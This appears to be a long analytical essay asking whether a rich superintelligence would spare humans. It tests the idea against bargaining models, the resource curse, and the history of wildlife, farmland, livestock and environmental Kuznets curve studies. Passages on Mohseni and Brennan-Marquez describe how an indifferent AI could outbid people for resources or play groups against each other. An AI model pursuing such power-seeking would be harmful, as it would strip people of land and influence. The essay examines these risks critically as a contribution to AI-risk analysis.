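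Mohseni calculates how much an AI must depend on people for both to gain from cooperating. An AI that could produce half as much without people as with them would give up at most half of its resources to keep their help. If it could produce 95% as much alone, it would give up at most 5%. People gain only if their share makes them better off than they were before AI, and better technology reduces the share they need. In Mohseni's formula, if technology makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, people need a tenth of the total, which is more than the 5% this AI would give up. If technology made resources a hundred times as productive, people would need only 1%, and both sides could gain, provided that 1% was also enough to keep people working.

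An AI's ability to produce more from the same resources doesn't affect this result, because it equally raises the value of human help and the value of what the AI gives up for it. The result depends only on how much the AI needs that help. If it needs none, an indifferent AI loses something on every unit of resources it leaves to people. Tractors and motor vehicles removed the need for horses and mules in the United States, and the animals' numbers then fell by more than half, according to figures Mohseni cites, even though they were no worse at their work than before.

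### Rulers who do not need their people

Some rulers have had so much wealth from other sources that they barely needed their subjects' labour. Countries rich in oil or minerals often have slow growth and widespread poverty, a pattern political scientists call the *resource curse*. One explanation is that a government funded by oil has little reason to pay for schools, since educated citizens wouldn't bring it much more revenue. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could have the same effect everywhere, which they call the "intelligence curse". In their view, once AI does the work, companies and governments will no longer need people as employees or taxpayers, and so will stop investing in them.

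Oil wealth does not always have this effect. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were poor in the 1970s, when each came under a ruler who stayed in power for decades, and both had a little over $8,000 of resource income per person in 1995–2014. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog think such differences depend on how threatened the ruling elite feels. A ruler who fears a revolt may spend money on the population to prevent one.

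This comparison is better evidence about people who control AI than about an AI that controls itself. Even a ruler with vast oil revenues needs soldiers, engineers and guards, any of whom might turn against him, while a superintelligence with its own robots would need none of them. But the rulers in these examples mostly neglected their people instead of killing them, and neglected people can often grow food or trade with one another. People neglected by an AI could do so only if it left them land and sunlight.

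Mohseni adds that some people would lose their protection before others. If many groups can supply what the AI needs, the AI can play them off against each other until each group accepts the least it will tolerate. A small group that controls something irreplaceable, such as the supply of computer chips, could prosper long after everyone else had lost their influence. Everyone else's living conditions would then depend on how that group treated them.

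If people were useless to a powerful agent, they would at least be spared the kind of exploitation that farm animals suffer. An agent that depends on people won't necessarily treat them well. In Mohseni's model, even an AI that can produce nothing without people can drive them below their former standard of living if it has enough bargaining power and they would be worse off if negotiations failed. It pays them only enough to keep them working, or to keep them from walking away.

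Mohseni credits Matthew Barnett with the related argument that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that if the AI can get everything it wants without touching what people have, they will be no worse off than before. But an AI that wants more land, energy or materials can leave people poorer by outbidding them, without attacking them. People who stop being useful are no longer like the beekeeper's bees in the earlier example, but they may still be like the ants where the builder wants to pour a foundation.

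### Ants, wolves and jellyfish

People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace, who researches the risks of AI, thinks humans don't trade with ants because they can't explain the job to them. Ants could do many things that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or carrying glue into cracks. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, so Grace guesses that a colony would work for around $5 a day, which buys less than ten minutes of a human cleaner's time. Humans and AIs can talk to each other, so they wouldn't face the communication problem that prevents trade with ants.

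Grace is probably right about the ants, but being able to talk is not enough. One reader replied that trade would also require that nobody could build something that did the ants' work with fewer resources. Power companies can talk to cyclists, for example, but don't hire them to pedal generators. Grace recognises that ants can do things people can't, whereas AI may eventually do everything people can. She thinks people might still have some niche uses for a while.

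Even ants that are useless to a householder could charge for leaving. If poison costs $20, the householder would gain by paying them $1 to leave and never return. But they can't charge more than it would cost to get rid of them, which may be only a few cents for a richer householder with better equipment. The householder could also threaten them, and would spend nothing if they believed the threat. Some ants might also take the money and stay, just as some humans would surely refuse to honour a bargain with an AI that had told them to leave their homes.

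Grace's ants also appear in *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, where Brennan-Marquez argues more generally that powerful agents with conflicting goals usually end up cooperating with, avoiding or ignoring each other. Gelada monkeys, for example, let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young. The wolves seem to find rodents more easily near the monkeys, and may keep other predators away in return. Swimmers avoid jellyfish instead of trying to exterminate them, and hardly anyone thinks about plankton. Brennan-Marquez infers that an AI is more likely to cooperate with, avoid or ignore humans than to wipe them out.

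Most pairs of species barely affect each other, so nearly any way of counting cases will make disaster look rare. A demolition company leaves almost every house in a city alone, but that doesn't make the people living on its next site any safer. Brennan-Marquez acknowledges that people have destroyed rainforest species without thinking about them, yet still classes indifference as one of the harmless outcomes.

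Brennan-Marquez also argues that greater ability shouldn't change the odds, because it makes people easier to avoid or cooperate with as well as easier to kill. But these need not become easier at the same rate. A swimmer can avoid jellyfish by choosing another beach, but someone who wants to build on a particular wetland can't avoid the frogs that live there. The frogs' fate depends on whether anyone wants the wetland, and better machinery makes more wetlands worth draining.

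## Wild animals, farm animals and land as humanity grew richer

Humanity's growth since 1850 provides a rough test of premises 2 and 3. The economic historians Bolt and van Zanden estimate that average world income per person rose from $1,225 in 1850 to $14,700 in 2016, measured in 2011 dollars. Over roughly the same period, the population grew from 1.2 billion to more than 8 billion. If wealth alone made the powerful stop taking from the weak, other species should have begun to recover during this time.

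### The weight of the world's mammals

*The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates the biomass, or total living weight, of wild mammals, domesticated mammals and people. In the 1850s, wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as people and domesticated mammals combined. According to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025), wild mammals now weigh about 60 million tonnes, while people and domesticated mammals weigh about 1,100 million.

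| Group | Around 1850 (million tonnes) | Today (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Wild land mammals | 50 | 20 |
| Wild marine mammals | 130 | 40 |
| People | 50 | 420 |
| Domesticated mammals | about 150 | about 680 |

(The figures are rounded, so they don't add up exactly.) About three-quarters of the loss by weight was at sea, mainly because of industrial whaling. Extinction counts would barely reflect this loss, since only about 2% of marine mammal species have died out since the 1850s.

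The figures for people and livestock rest on fairly good population data, but those for wild animals do not. For marine mammals, the researchers used a model based on population estimates and catch records. *New research highlights dramatic decline in global biomass of wild mammals* (Pinnock, 2025) reports that, for land mammals, they had historical numbers for only 37 large species out of about 6,400. They assumed that the other species had the same biomass in 1850 as they do now, which probably understates the decline.

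Even today's total is uncertain. *The global biomass of wild mammals*, an earlier paper by the same group, estimated the weight of wild land mammals at 20 million tonnes, with a 95% range of 13 to 38 million. Critics using local population densities estimated 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) answered in *Reply to Santini et al* that about 85% of this weight came from ten species and that the critics' method implied implausibly large populations.

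This dispute affects the total more than the decline. Because the researchers held the total weight of the unrecorded species constant, the whole fall of about 30 million tonnes comes from the 37 species with records. If the unrecorded species weigh 18 million tonnes more than the researchers estimated, the totals for 1850 and today both rise by that amount, and the fall is 44% instead of 60%.

The combined weight of people and livestock grew by about 900 million tonnes, over six times what wild mammals lost. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) attributes much of this growth to fossil fuels, synthetic fertiliser and better crops, which supplied energy that wild animals had never had. Humanity had found an enormous new source of supply, much as Tipler expects AIs to do in space, but it kept taking from the old one too. Benson-Tilsen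 and Soares's model predicts this for an agent that can use both.

Some wild animals have recovered. Marine mammals have increased moderately in recent decades, and white-tailed deer have rebounded in North America. These deer now make up about 12% of the weight of all wild land mammals, according to Our World in Data's *Just ten species make up almost half the weight* (2025). Deer have benefited from the loss of wolves and other predators, which people find much harder to live beside. Foxes and rabbits also manage well enough around farms and cities. So an animal's prospects seem to depend partly on whether it gets in people's way, and greater wealth doesn't change whether it does.

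### Losses before anyone was rich

Wild mammals had already declined greatly by 1850. More than 178 of the world's large mammal species disappeared in a wave of extinctions that began tens of thousands of years ago (Ritchie, 2021). Researchers have long debated how much hunting and a changing climate each contributed. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* supports the hunting explanation, finding that even among large species that still exist, declines followed the spread of humans rather than changes in climate.

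Our World in Data puts the total weight of wild land mammals at about 120 million tonnes 100,000 years ago and 90 million 10,000 years ago. Combined with Greenspoon and colleagues' estimates, these figures imply that wild land mammals lost about 58% of their total weight in the 100,000 years before 1850, and about 60% of what remained in the 170 years since. The first loss was larger in tonnes, but the second happened hundreds of times faster.

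The prehistoric figures are very rough. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues that the media and campaigners have largely ignored this uncertainty. The paper on prehistoric declines includes an alternative calculation, based on nineteenth-century numbers of bison and elephants, that gives about 3 billion tonnes of carbon in large animals alone. That is about 18 billion tonnes of live weight, or 150 times the usual estimate. If this is even roughly right, nearly all the loss came before 1850.

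Either way, people did enormous damage before they were rich. A defender of the abundance argument could cite this as evidence for premise 1, that the powerful take what they need, because the hunters were hungry. But the argument also implies that people should take less once they no longer need to, and the decline sped up as they became richer.

### More people or richer people

The decline might have sped up because there were more people, because each of them was richer, or both. Environmental researchers often separate these with a simple identity:

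impact = population × income per person × impact per unit of income

The identity is always true because population and income cancel out on the right-hand side. It is useful only for organising the figures.

Farmland is a convenient measure of impact because it is probably the main way people displace wild land animals. Klein Goldewijk and colleagues (2017), in *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene*, estimate that crops covered 578 million hectares in 1850 and grazing land another 1,192 million. By 2015, these had grown to 1,591 million and 3,241 million. Using the income figure for 2016, the identity gives:

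| | 1850 | 2015–16 | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1.2 billion | 7.26 billion | 6.0 |
| Income per person | $1,225 | $14,700 | 12.0 |
| Farmland per $1,000 of income | 1.20 hectares | 0.045 hectares | 0.038 |
| Total farmland | 1,770 million hectares | 4,832 million hectares | 2.7 |

Humanity's total income grew about 73-fold, while its farmland grew less than threefold. Farmland per $1,000 of income fell by 96%, partly because yields rose and partly because people spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer.

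Farmland per person fell from about 1.5 hectares to 0.67. At 0.67 hectares each, 1.2 billion people would have needed 800 million hectares, less than half of what people farmed in 1850. If 7.26 billion people had each used as much as people did in 1850, they would have needed 10,700 million hectares, or 82% of all land outside Antarctica. On this reading, population growth alone would have expanded farmland by more than it actually grew, and growing richer limited the expansion.

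That reading is too favourable to wealth, because the three factors aren't independent. Fertiliser and machinery raised incomes and yields, and they also fed billions more people. But birth rates have usually fallen as countries became richer, so the population might still have grown large if the world had stayed poor. We can't infer from the identity how any one factor would have changed if another had been different.

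It also matters who counts as the powerful agent. The average person became richer and used less land, but humanity as a whole, whose total wealth also depends on its population, used nearly three times as much land as before. If an AI could turn spare resources into more copies of itself, we would similarly have to decide whether the agent is each copy or all of them together.

A longer or more precise global series wouldn't show whether rising wealth caused these changes, because population, income, trade, fossil-fuel use and scientific knowledge all rose together over these years. Any two things that rise steadily for 170 years will be correlated, whether or not one causes the other. There is no second Earth with 8 billion poor people to compare with ours, and wild animals might have fared even worse there.

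The record counts against the prediction that a twelvefold rise in average income is enough to make people stop taking from other species. But premise 3 refers only to "some level of wealth", and the world may not have reached it. The world's average income in 2016 was $14,700, about what people in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had in 1950. This kind of history cannot refute the premise unless we know the level of wealth at which taking should stop.

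### Whether farmland has peaked

The best global evidence that humanity might stop taking more land is that farmland has more or less stopped expanding. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Land statistics 2001–2023* (2025) reports that agricultural land covered 4,800 million hectares in 2023, more than a third of the world's land and about 2% less than in 2001. Over that period, pasture shrank by 150 million hectares, while cropland grew by 78 million.

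Three datasets disagree about the total area of farmland, but all put its peak between 1990 and 2000, according to TABLE (2022), a group that examines debates about food. The World Economic Forum (2022), republishing an analysis by Our World in Data, dates the peak in one of them to the early 2000s and notes a small rebound since. Pasture is the least reliable part of all these figures because it is hard to say where a grazed hillside stops being pasture, and the official data depend on censuses, countries' own reports and experts' guesses. A 2% fall is small enough that it might be a measurement error, but farmland has clearly not kept growing at its old pace.

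Farmers needed only 4,800 million hectares in 2023 because getting more from existing fields had become cheaper than clearing new ones. At 2001 levels of productivity, they would have needed more than 7,600 million to produce as much. People don't seem to have stopped wanting more, since output per person was still rising. From 2001 to 2023, the value of farm output per hectare rose by over 60%, while the population grew by about 30%.

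The abundance argument doesn't mention that taking can stop this way. Under the net-gain rule, technology made new land less valuable to people by improving the land they already had. But technology can also make more land worth clearing, as with the frogs' wetland. Permanent crops such as oil palm, cocoa and coffee covered over 40% more land in 2023 than in 2001. None of these is a staple grain, and much of the demand comes from people who already have enough to eat.

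The global total also combines gains in some regions with losses in others. Cropland grew by 75 million hectares in Africa, 25 million in South America and 20 million in South-eastern Asia, but shrank by 25 million in Northern America and by smaller amounts in eastern and southern Europe. An abandoned wheat field in Kansas does not help an animal whose forest in Africa has become a farm, and the field may take many decades to become good habitat again.

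That pattern fits the idea that countries clear land while poor and release some of it once rich. Average income in sub-Saharan Africa was $3,491 in 2016, almost the same as in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand in 1850 ($3,474), when settlers there were clearing land on a vast scale. (Bolt and van Zanden rate the early African figures as highly speculative, but the recent ones are much better.) Africa might therefore also stop clearing land eventually. But rich countries can import food instead of growing it, which may only move the clearing elsewhere.

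### Meat and confinement

People harm wild animals mainly because they want the animals' land or, in the case of whales, their bodies. Farm animals are different because people breed them to use them, so a society that no longer wanted them would have far fewer. Their numbers are therefore a separate test of wealth's effects, and a harder one for the abundance argument to pass.

World meat production rose from about 70 million tonnes in the early 1960s to about 360 million in 2022, according to FAO data, while the population grew about 2.6-fold. As people grew richer, farmland per person fell, but meat production per person roughly doubled, from about 23 kilograms a year to 45.

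People now kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, the great majority of them chickens. Poultry probably weigh more than twice as much as all the world's wild birds, though estimates of the wild birds' total weight vary nearly fivefold. Farmed pigs weigh as much as all marine mammals combined.

The weight of domesticated mammals per person has fallen since 1850, from roughly 120 kilograms to 85. One reason is that tractors and lorries have replaced many working horses and oxen. Another is that farm animals now grow much faster and die much younger, so a herd of a given weight yields far more meat in a year. The figure also excludes poultry, which have increased most. Each person could therefore be using many more animals even though the weight of livestock per person has fallen.

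People in the richest countries do show signs of having as much meat as they want. *Are We Approaching Peak Meat Consumption?* (Whitton et al., 2021) compared 35 countries and found that meat consumption no longer rose with income above about $40,000 per person. In Germany, consumption fell from around 60 kilograms per person in the early 2010s to a little over 50 a decade later. In the United States, it dipped after the 2008 recession but then returned to about its previous level.

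We would expect a limit like this for a satiable want, because people can eat only so much. But the limit is high. Americans eat more than twice as much meat as the average person in the world, and *Livestock–wildlife interactions*, a review of farming and conservation, predicts that animal production will keep growing, especially in developing countries. If everyone eventually ate as much meat as people in rich countries do now, the number of farm animals would again increase greatly before demand was satisfied.

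People can also kill many more animals without eating more meat, by switching to smaller ones. A steer yields about 250 kilograms of meat or more, and a chicken less than two. Someone who replaces beef with the same weight of chicken may therefore be responsible for over a hundred times as many deaths. The animals' lives may also be worse, since most of those chickens live in crowded sheds, while many cattle spend at least part of their lives outdoors.

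TABLE attributes part of the decline in pasture to a shift from grazing to intensive systems in which animals eat grain. Animals confined in feedlots or sheds usually need less land per kilogram of meat than grazing animals do, even counting the land that grows their feed. So some of what looks like growing restraint towards wild animals came from treating farm animals more harshly.

### Animal-welfare rules and income

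Some rich societies have begun to limit what farmers may do to animals. In the early 1990s, Switzerland ended battery cages, which are bare and too small for hens to spread their wings. The European Union's ban took full effect in 2012, though it still allows larger cages with perches and nests. The economist Joshua Frank asked in *Is There an "Animal Welfare Kuznets Curve"?* (2008) whether the treatment of animals first worsens and then improves as income grows. He found that data from different countries and from United States history were consistent with such a curve, but warned that the data were very limited.

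A curve like this would be easy to explain. Poor countries have few factory farms to regulate, and factory farming spreads as people can afford more meat. Later, the extra cost of keeping hens out of cages becomes a trivial part of a household's budget, so even a mild dislike of cages can be enough to change the law. As in the earlier calculation, wealth would let a small existing concern decide the outcome.

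Even where people do care about animals, richer places don't reliably have stricter rules on how they are treated. The United States is richer per person than nearly every country in the European Union, yet it has no federal law governing how farmers keep animals raised for food. Voters in California and Massachusetts approved ballot measures banning the sale of eggs from hens in cramped cages, while other states of similar wealth have no such ban.

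## Testing whether harm to nature falls at high income

Joshua Frank's curve for the treatment of animals adapts the environmental Kuznets curve, a hypothesis that economists have tested far more often. The economist Simon Kuznets suggested in 1955 that income inequality first rises and then falls as a country develops. In the early 1990s, other economists proposed that damage to the environment follows the same pattern.

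Stern (2015), in *The environmental Kuznets curve after 25 years*, traces the idea that environmental harm falls at high income to a dispute over the North American Free Trade Agreement. Critics warned that the growth it brought would damage Mexico's environment. The economists Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger responded in 1991 with air measurements from cities around the world. Levels of sulphur dioxide and fine smoke rose until a country's income per person reached about $4,000–5,000, then fell. Mexico was already near that income, so they expected growth to clean its air. The World Bank took up the argument in 1992, and the economist Wilfred Beckerman wrote that becoming rich was probably the only way for most countries to get a decent environment.

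The curve makes the abundance argument testable because it predicts a *turning point*, the income at which harm stops rising and starts to fall. Researchers can look for one in data from countries that are already rich.

But finding a curve would not establish premise 3. People just past the turning point still do nearly as much harm as people at the peak. Supporters of the curve also explain it partly by concern for the environment. The World Bank, for example, expected richer people to demand a cleaner environment and to have more money to spend on one. A well-established curve would therefore be evidence that wealth helps people act on concern they already have, but much weaker evidence about how wealth would affect an indifferent agent.

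### The equation and its turning point

Studies usually fit an equation like this:

ln E = a + b₁ ln Y + b₂ (ln Y)²

E is harm per person, such as tonnes of sulphur dioxide, and Y is income per person. Researchers estimate a, b₁ and b₂ from data, often allowing a to vary between countries and years. If b₁ is positive and b₂ is negative, harm rises and then falls as income grows.

When income rises by 1%, harm changes by about b₁ + 2b₂ ln Y per cent. Harm peaks where this is zero, so at the turning point

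ln Y = −b₁ / (2b₂).

Suppose b₁ is 4 and b₂ is −0.2. Harm then peaks where ln Y is 4/0.4, or 10, which is an income of about $22,000. Another 1% of income goes with 0.8% more harm at an income of $3,000 and 0.4% less at $60,000.

Harm falls slowly past the turning point. Someone with an income of $60,000, nearly three times the turning point, still does 82% as much harm as someone at the peak. Harm doesn't fall back to its level at $3,000 until income reaches about $162,000.

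The turning point is also very sensitive to the estimates. It would be $268,000 if b₂ were −0.16, and about $4,200 if b₂ were −0.24. In a real study, errors in the two coefficients tend to offset each other, but the results still vary widely. *The Environmental Kuznets Curve* (Stern, 2003) lists ten studies of sulphur pollution with turning points ranging from about $3,000 to $101,000.

### Which kinds of pollution fit the curve

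Even the early research found the curve only for some kinds of harm. Nemat Shafik's work for the World Bank found it for urban air pollution, with turning points at incomes between $3,000 and $4,000. But city waste and carbon dioxide emissions per person kept rising with income, and deforestation showed no relation to income.

One of Stern's several statistical objections to the studies that followed is that the estimated income at which harm starts to fall depends on which countries a study includes. Stern and Michael Common, using data from only members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated that sulphur emissions start to fall at an income of about $9,000. When they added poorer countries, the estimate rose above $100,000. No country had reached that income, so the higher estimate means that, for practical purposes, emissions keep rising with income.

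Another objection is that income and pollution both drift over time, and two drifting series can seem related when they aren't. Stern cites an experiment in which researchers generated unrelated drifting series and tested them for an inverted U. They found the pattern in 40% of cases.

The third concerns cleaner technology, which spreads to rich and poor countries alike. In Stern's estimates, 1% more income goes with roughly 0.85–0.9% more industrial emissions, with no downturn within the range of incomes in the data. But sulphur and greenhouse gas emissions fall by 1–1.5% a year in a typical country whose economy isn't growing.

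Those two effects can produce what looks like a Kuznets curve. Suppose 1% more income always adds 0.85% to emissions, while better technology cuts them by 1.5% a year everywhere. Emissions then fall by about 0.65% a year in a rich country growing at 1% a year and rise by about 3.6% a year in a middle-income country growing at 6%, even though more income increases emissions in both.

The curve does hold for the concentration of fine particles in the air. Stern finds a turning point near the average country's income, although the estimate is imprecise and the improvement at higher incomes is small. This is the kind of pollution we would most expect wealth to reduce, because people breathe the smoke they make. Rich people who clean up their own air are protecting themselves, so this result does not show that abundance stops people from harming others.

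### Tests on forests and species

Harm to other species is therefore the more relevant test. In 2001, Robin Naidoo and Wiktor Adamowicz compared the numbers of threatened species in seven groups across 137 countries. They found a Kuznets curve for birds only. Richer countries had more threatened plants, amphibians, reptiles and invertebrates.

Wealth had no visible benefit for beetles. Dietz and Adger (2003), in *Economic growth, biodiversity loss and conservation effort*, suggest that birds may do better because people like them and protect them first. If so, wealth helped the animals people already cared about, as the small-concern version of the abundance argument would predict.

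Dietz and Adger wanted to measure the loss of species, not just the number under threat. Nobody has yearly counts of all the species in a tropical country, so they estimated them from the area of forest, using a rule of thumb from ecology:

S = cAᶻ

The study estimated species numbers with the equation S = cA^z, where S is the number of species, A is the area of habitat, and c and z are constants. It set z at 0.25, so a country that loses half its forest eventually keeps 0.5^0.25, or 84%, of its forest species. It applied this equation to about 35 tropical countries between 1972 and 1992, gave each country its own baseline, and controlled for population, democracy and forest area. It concluded that no environmental Kuznets curve exists for species.

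Dietz and Adger's results support this less strongly than their conclusion suggests. They expected species to decline as income rose, but a doubling of income was associated with about one percentage point more of a country's species surviving. They attributed this to poor data, which is plausible because the formula gave an average loss of only 2.5%, leaving little for income to explain. They also never fitted a curve that falls and then rises, because they thought the number of species could not recover.

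Mills and Waite (2009), in *Economic prosperity, biodiversity conservation, and the environmental Kuznets curve*, fitted the missing curve to the same data using *quantile regression*. An ordinary regression estimates the average outcome at each income, while a quantile regression can also estimate outcomes among the worst or best cases. At first they found that the share of species surviving fell and then rose again as income increased, as the hypothesis predicts, especially among the cases with the heaviest losses.

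When they then gave each country its own baseline, the curve turned upside down. When they analysed each region separately, only Africa still gave some support to the hypothesis, except in the cases with the heaviest losses.

A study can reach opposite results depending on whether it compares countries with each other or each country with its own past. In an invented example, country A's yearly forest loss rises from 1% to 1.2% as its income rises from $2,000 to $3,000, and country B's rises from 0.3% to 0.4% as its income rises from $8,000 to $12,000. Comparing the two countries suggests that wealth protects forests, because the richer one clears less. But both cleared more as they grew richer, and B may have cleared less all along for some other reason, such as steep land.

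Mills and Waite also looked at the five richest countries in the data, which accounted for most of the apparent recovery. None of them regained forest between 1972 and 1992. In the 1990s, Brazil and Venezuela each lost about 4% of their remaining forest, and Mexico and Malaysia lost more than most of the poorer countries did. Gabon lost only 0.5%.

Gabon is the closest of these to Tipler's picture of an agent with plenty of resources elsewhere. Oil made up 69% of its exports in 2002, so it had another source of income and kept nearly all its forest. But Venezuela lost forest eight times as fast, even though oil made up 73% of its exports. Gabon's population was also very sparse.

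Dietz and Adger reviewed studies that look directly at deforestation, and most of these also rejected the curve, particularly those that allowed for differences between countries. One that found a curve covered 66 countries in Latin America, Africa and Asia, including many with little rainforest. Dietz and Adger warn that in such data a new plantation can be mistaken for recovering forest, even though it may contain few of the original species.

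### A second turn upwards

*The N-shaped environmental Kuznets curve for biodiversity loss* (Yiew, Lau and colleagues, 2025) tested a more complicated curve on data from 16 countries in South and Southeast Asia between 2013 and 2019. It added a cubed income term, which allows the curve to bend twice. In all eight groups of species studied, the number of threatened species rose with income, then fell, then rose again. The first turning point was between $11,607 and $16,329, depending on the group, and the second was between $38,880 and $52,303.

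If this were right, rising wealth would reduce harm only for a while, which is worse for the abundance argument than harm that doesn't start falling until income is very high. But the result depends on very few countries. Malaysia's average income was about $11,300, and only Brunei ($32,600) and Singapore ($55,800) were much richer. The fall therefore comes mostly from comparing Malaysia's 1,351 threatened species with Brunei's 212, and the second rise from comparing Brunei with Singapore, which had 300.

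Malaysia is more than 50 times the size of Brunei and has far more species that could be threatened. The equation controls for farmland area and corruption, but not for a country's total area or number of species. Seven years is also too short for any of these countries to pass through the whole N-shaped curve. Nepal, for example, would have to become about 70 times richer to reach Singapore's income.

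The choice of equation also affects the result. With only income and its square, data for the same region and years give an ordinary inverted U for every group of species. Taken alone, that curve suggests that growth eventually solves the problem, contrary to what the N suggests. The data aren't enough to determine which is right, because an equation with two bends will usually fit a scatter of points at least as well as an equation with one.

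### Following the same places over time

Sol (2018), in *Economics in the Anthropocene*, calculated expected extinction rates for 557 regions over the coming century and found higher rates where income per person and population density were higher. This result is no more reliable than the comparisons between countries that link wealth to less harm, because rich regions may differ from poor ones in many other ways.

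A better test follows the same places over time. *Economic Activity and Biodiversity in the United States* (Liang, Rudik and Zou, 2021) used millions of counts of birds, mammals, fish and other species at fixed sites between 1960 and 2015. When a state's income per person rose by 1% relative to the national trend, its sites had 3.6% fewer individual animals and plants and 1.6% fewer species.

These two figures describe how sites respond when a state's economy does better or worse than the rest of the country's, and even then they seem surprisingly large. They can't describe long-run growth, because a tripling of income would then eliminate 98% of the individuals at an average site.

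The evidence is more convincing about the direction of the effect than about its size. Some hidden cause might both raise production and harm wildlife, so Liang and colleagues also used national military build-ups, which send more money to some states than to others for reasons unrelated to local wildlife. The extra production from this spending again reduced the number of individuals and of species, by somewhat more than the first method suggested. Air pollution explained roughly a third of the damage.

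Americans were already among the richest people in the world in 1960. If the turning point were anywhere near $22,000, higher income should have gone with less harm in most of these years. Liang and colleagues estimated an average effect, so they could have missed a fall in harm at the very highest incomes. They did find that wildlife recovered in counties where the government enforced stricter limits on air pollution, and that protected areas may weaken the effect of growth.

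### Objections from the curve's defenders

The American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), which favours free markets, argues in an article that many studies miss the curve because they include both income and farmland as possible explanations for environmental harm. Countries tend to use less farmland as they grow rich, so these studies can't easily separate the two effects. AIER points to a study that avoids this problem and finds a curve.

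Suppose wealth saves species only by reducing farmland. A study that compares countries with the same amount of farmland will then find no benefit from wealth, because the comparison removes the only way wealth could help. This problem would remain even if wealth and farmland were only weakly correlated.

Yiew and colleagues control for farmland and still find a range of incomes over which harm falls, so the objection can't explain their result. It is stronger against Dietz and Adger and against Mills and Waite, although they control for forest rather than farmland. They calculate a country's surviving species from its forest area and then include forest area as an explanatory variable. Income can then explain only the variation that forest area doesn't. Mills and Waite's upside-down curve comes from this kind of analysis, so it is poor evidence that wealth harms forests. Their observation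 that the five richest countries were still losing forest doesn't depend on that analysis.

Leaving farmland out also has a drawback, because a country can reduce its own farmland by importing food grown on cleared land abroad.

AIER also argues that studies that find no curve tend to omit institutions, such as secure property rights. It reports that studies that include a measure of economic freedom find it benefits biodiversity, and that some fish stocks are recovering where somebody owns the right to fish them. Dietz and Adger, and later Mills and Waite, included an index of democracy, but democracy isn't the same as property rights. Yiew and colleagues found fewer threatened species where governments controlled corruption better.

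Omitted variables don't all make wealth look good for nature, however. *Economic inequality predicts biodiversity loss* (2007) found more threatened or declining species in countries and US states with greater income inequality, even after allowing for average income. A country that grows richer could therefore do more harm or less, depending on who receives the money.

If good institutions rather than wealth protect species, the abundance argument gains little support, because a law against overfishing restrains a poor fleet as well as a rich one. AIER itself concludes that the benefit of wealth depends on the quality of institutions.

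### Harm that arrives a century late

Species can take a long time to die out after people destroy their habitat. Dullinger and colleagues (2013) found that the number of threatened species in 22 European countries reflected past economic conditions better than present ones, indicating a long delay. Frédéric Gosselin later showed that much of the evidence disappeared under more suitable statistics. But Gosselin and Callois (2021) also found a delay when they used better methods in *On the time lag between human activity and biodiversity in Europe*.

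They studied nine groups of species, from mosses to mammals, in the same countries. Economic data for 1900 predicted today's shares of extinct and threatened species better than data for 1950, which did better than data for 2000. The best single predictor was the size of the economy in 1900 per unit of land. For a country where 3% of species are extinct and 30% of the rest are threatened, doubling the 1900 figure would raise those shares to about 4.2% and 33.5%.

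Gosselin and Callois estimate the delay at roughly a century, but they can't date it precisely because the countries with the densest economies were mostly the same in 1900 and 2000. With only 22 countries, a few unusual ones could also affect the ranking.

The delay between damage and extinction can mislead researchers in either direction. An old industrial country may have many threatened species because of what it did in 1900, and researchers who use today's income will attribute them to its present wealth. A country that became rich recently may look harmless because most of the extinctions it has caused are still to come. This problem affects any study that compares current income with current threatened species, including those by Naidoo and Adamowicz, Sol, and Yiew and colleagues. Dietz and Adger partly avoid it by estimating how many species will survive in the end.

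### A falling rate and a shrinking stock

Suppose the defenders are right and the rate of loss follows a perfect Kuznets curve. The following table describes an imaginary country whose income at least doubles every decade. Its rate of forest clearance peaks when income reaches $10,000 and then falls to zero. The last column uses Dietz and Adger's rule to estimate how many of the original species can survive in the remaining forest.

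| Income per person | Forest cleared during the decade | Original forest left | Species that can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 2% | 98.0% | 99.5% |
| $5,000 | 6% | 92.1% | 98.0% |
| $10,000 | 10% | 82.9% | 95.4% |
| $20,000 | 6% | 77.9% | 94.0% |
| $40,000 | 2% | 76.4% | 93.5% |
| $80,000 | 0% | 76.4% | 93.5% |

The rate of clearing (second column) rises and then falls, as the hypothesis predicts, with a turning point at $10,000. But the amount of forest left (third column) shrinks in every decade until the last, and the monkeys living there never get any of it back. More than a quarter of the clearing happens after the turning point.

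For the forest to recover, the deforestation rate would have to become negative, meaning that more forest grows back than people clear. The standard equation can't represent a negative rate because it uses the logarithm of harm, and negative numbers have no real logarithm. Stern notes that deforestation is an exception for this reason, and that researchers should use a different form of equation for it.

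Harm to nature can continue worldwide long after average income reaches the turning point, because most people may still earn far less than the average. If nine people earn $2,000 each and a tenth earns $82,000, their average income is $10,000. In *Economic growth and environmental degradation* (1996), Stern and two colleagues assumed that published curves were correct and combined them with the World Bank's growth forecasts for each country up to 2025. In their projections, sulphur dioxide emissions rose throughout the period, and tropical deforestation continued at a constant rate.

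The same difficulty applies to the earlier calculation in which an agent with logarithmic utility spares the weak once it has about a million units. The agent must first pass through every lower level of wealth, and the weak must survive until it gets there.

### What later wealth can restore

Rich countries do make more effort to protect nature in some respects. Dietz and Adger found that in 141 countries between 1950 and 1991, the share of land under official protection tended to rise with income. Richer countries also filed somewhat more of the reports required by the international treaty on trade in endangered species. A rise in income from $500 to $20,000 per person went with an increase of about 20 percentage points in the share of required reports filed. Neither relationship was strong, and Gosselin and Callois found no link between economic conditions and the share of protected land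 in their 22 European countries.

Dietz and Adger argue that such efforts can only slow the decline, because new species evolve far more slowly than people are destroying existing ones. On this view, the number of species can level off as a country grows rich but can't recover.

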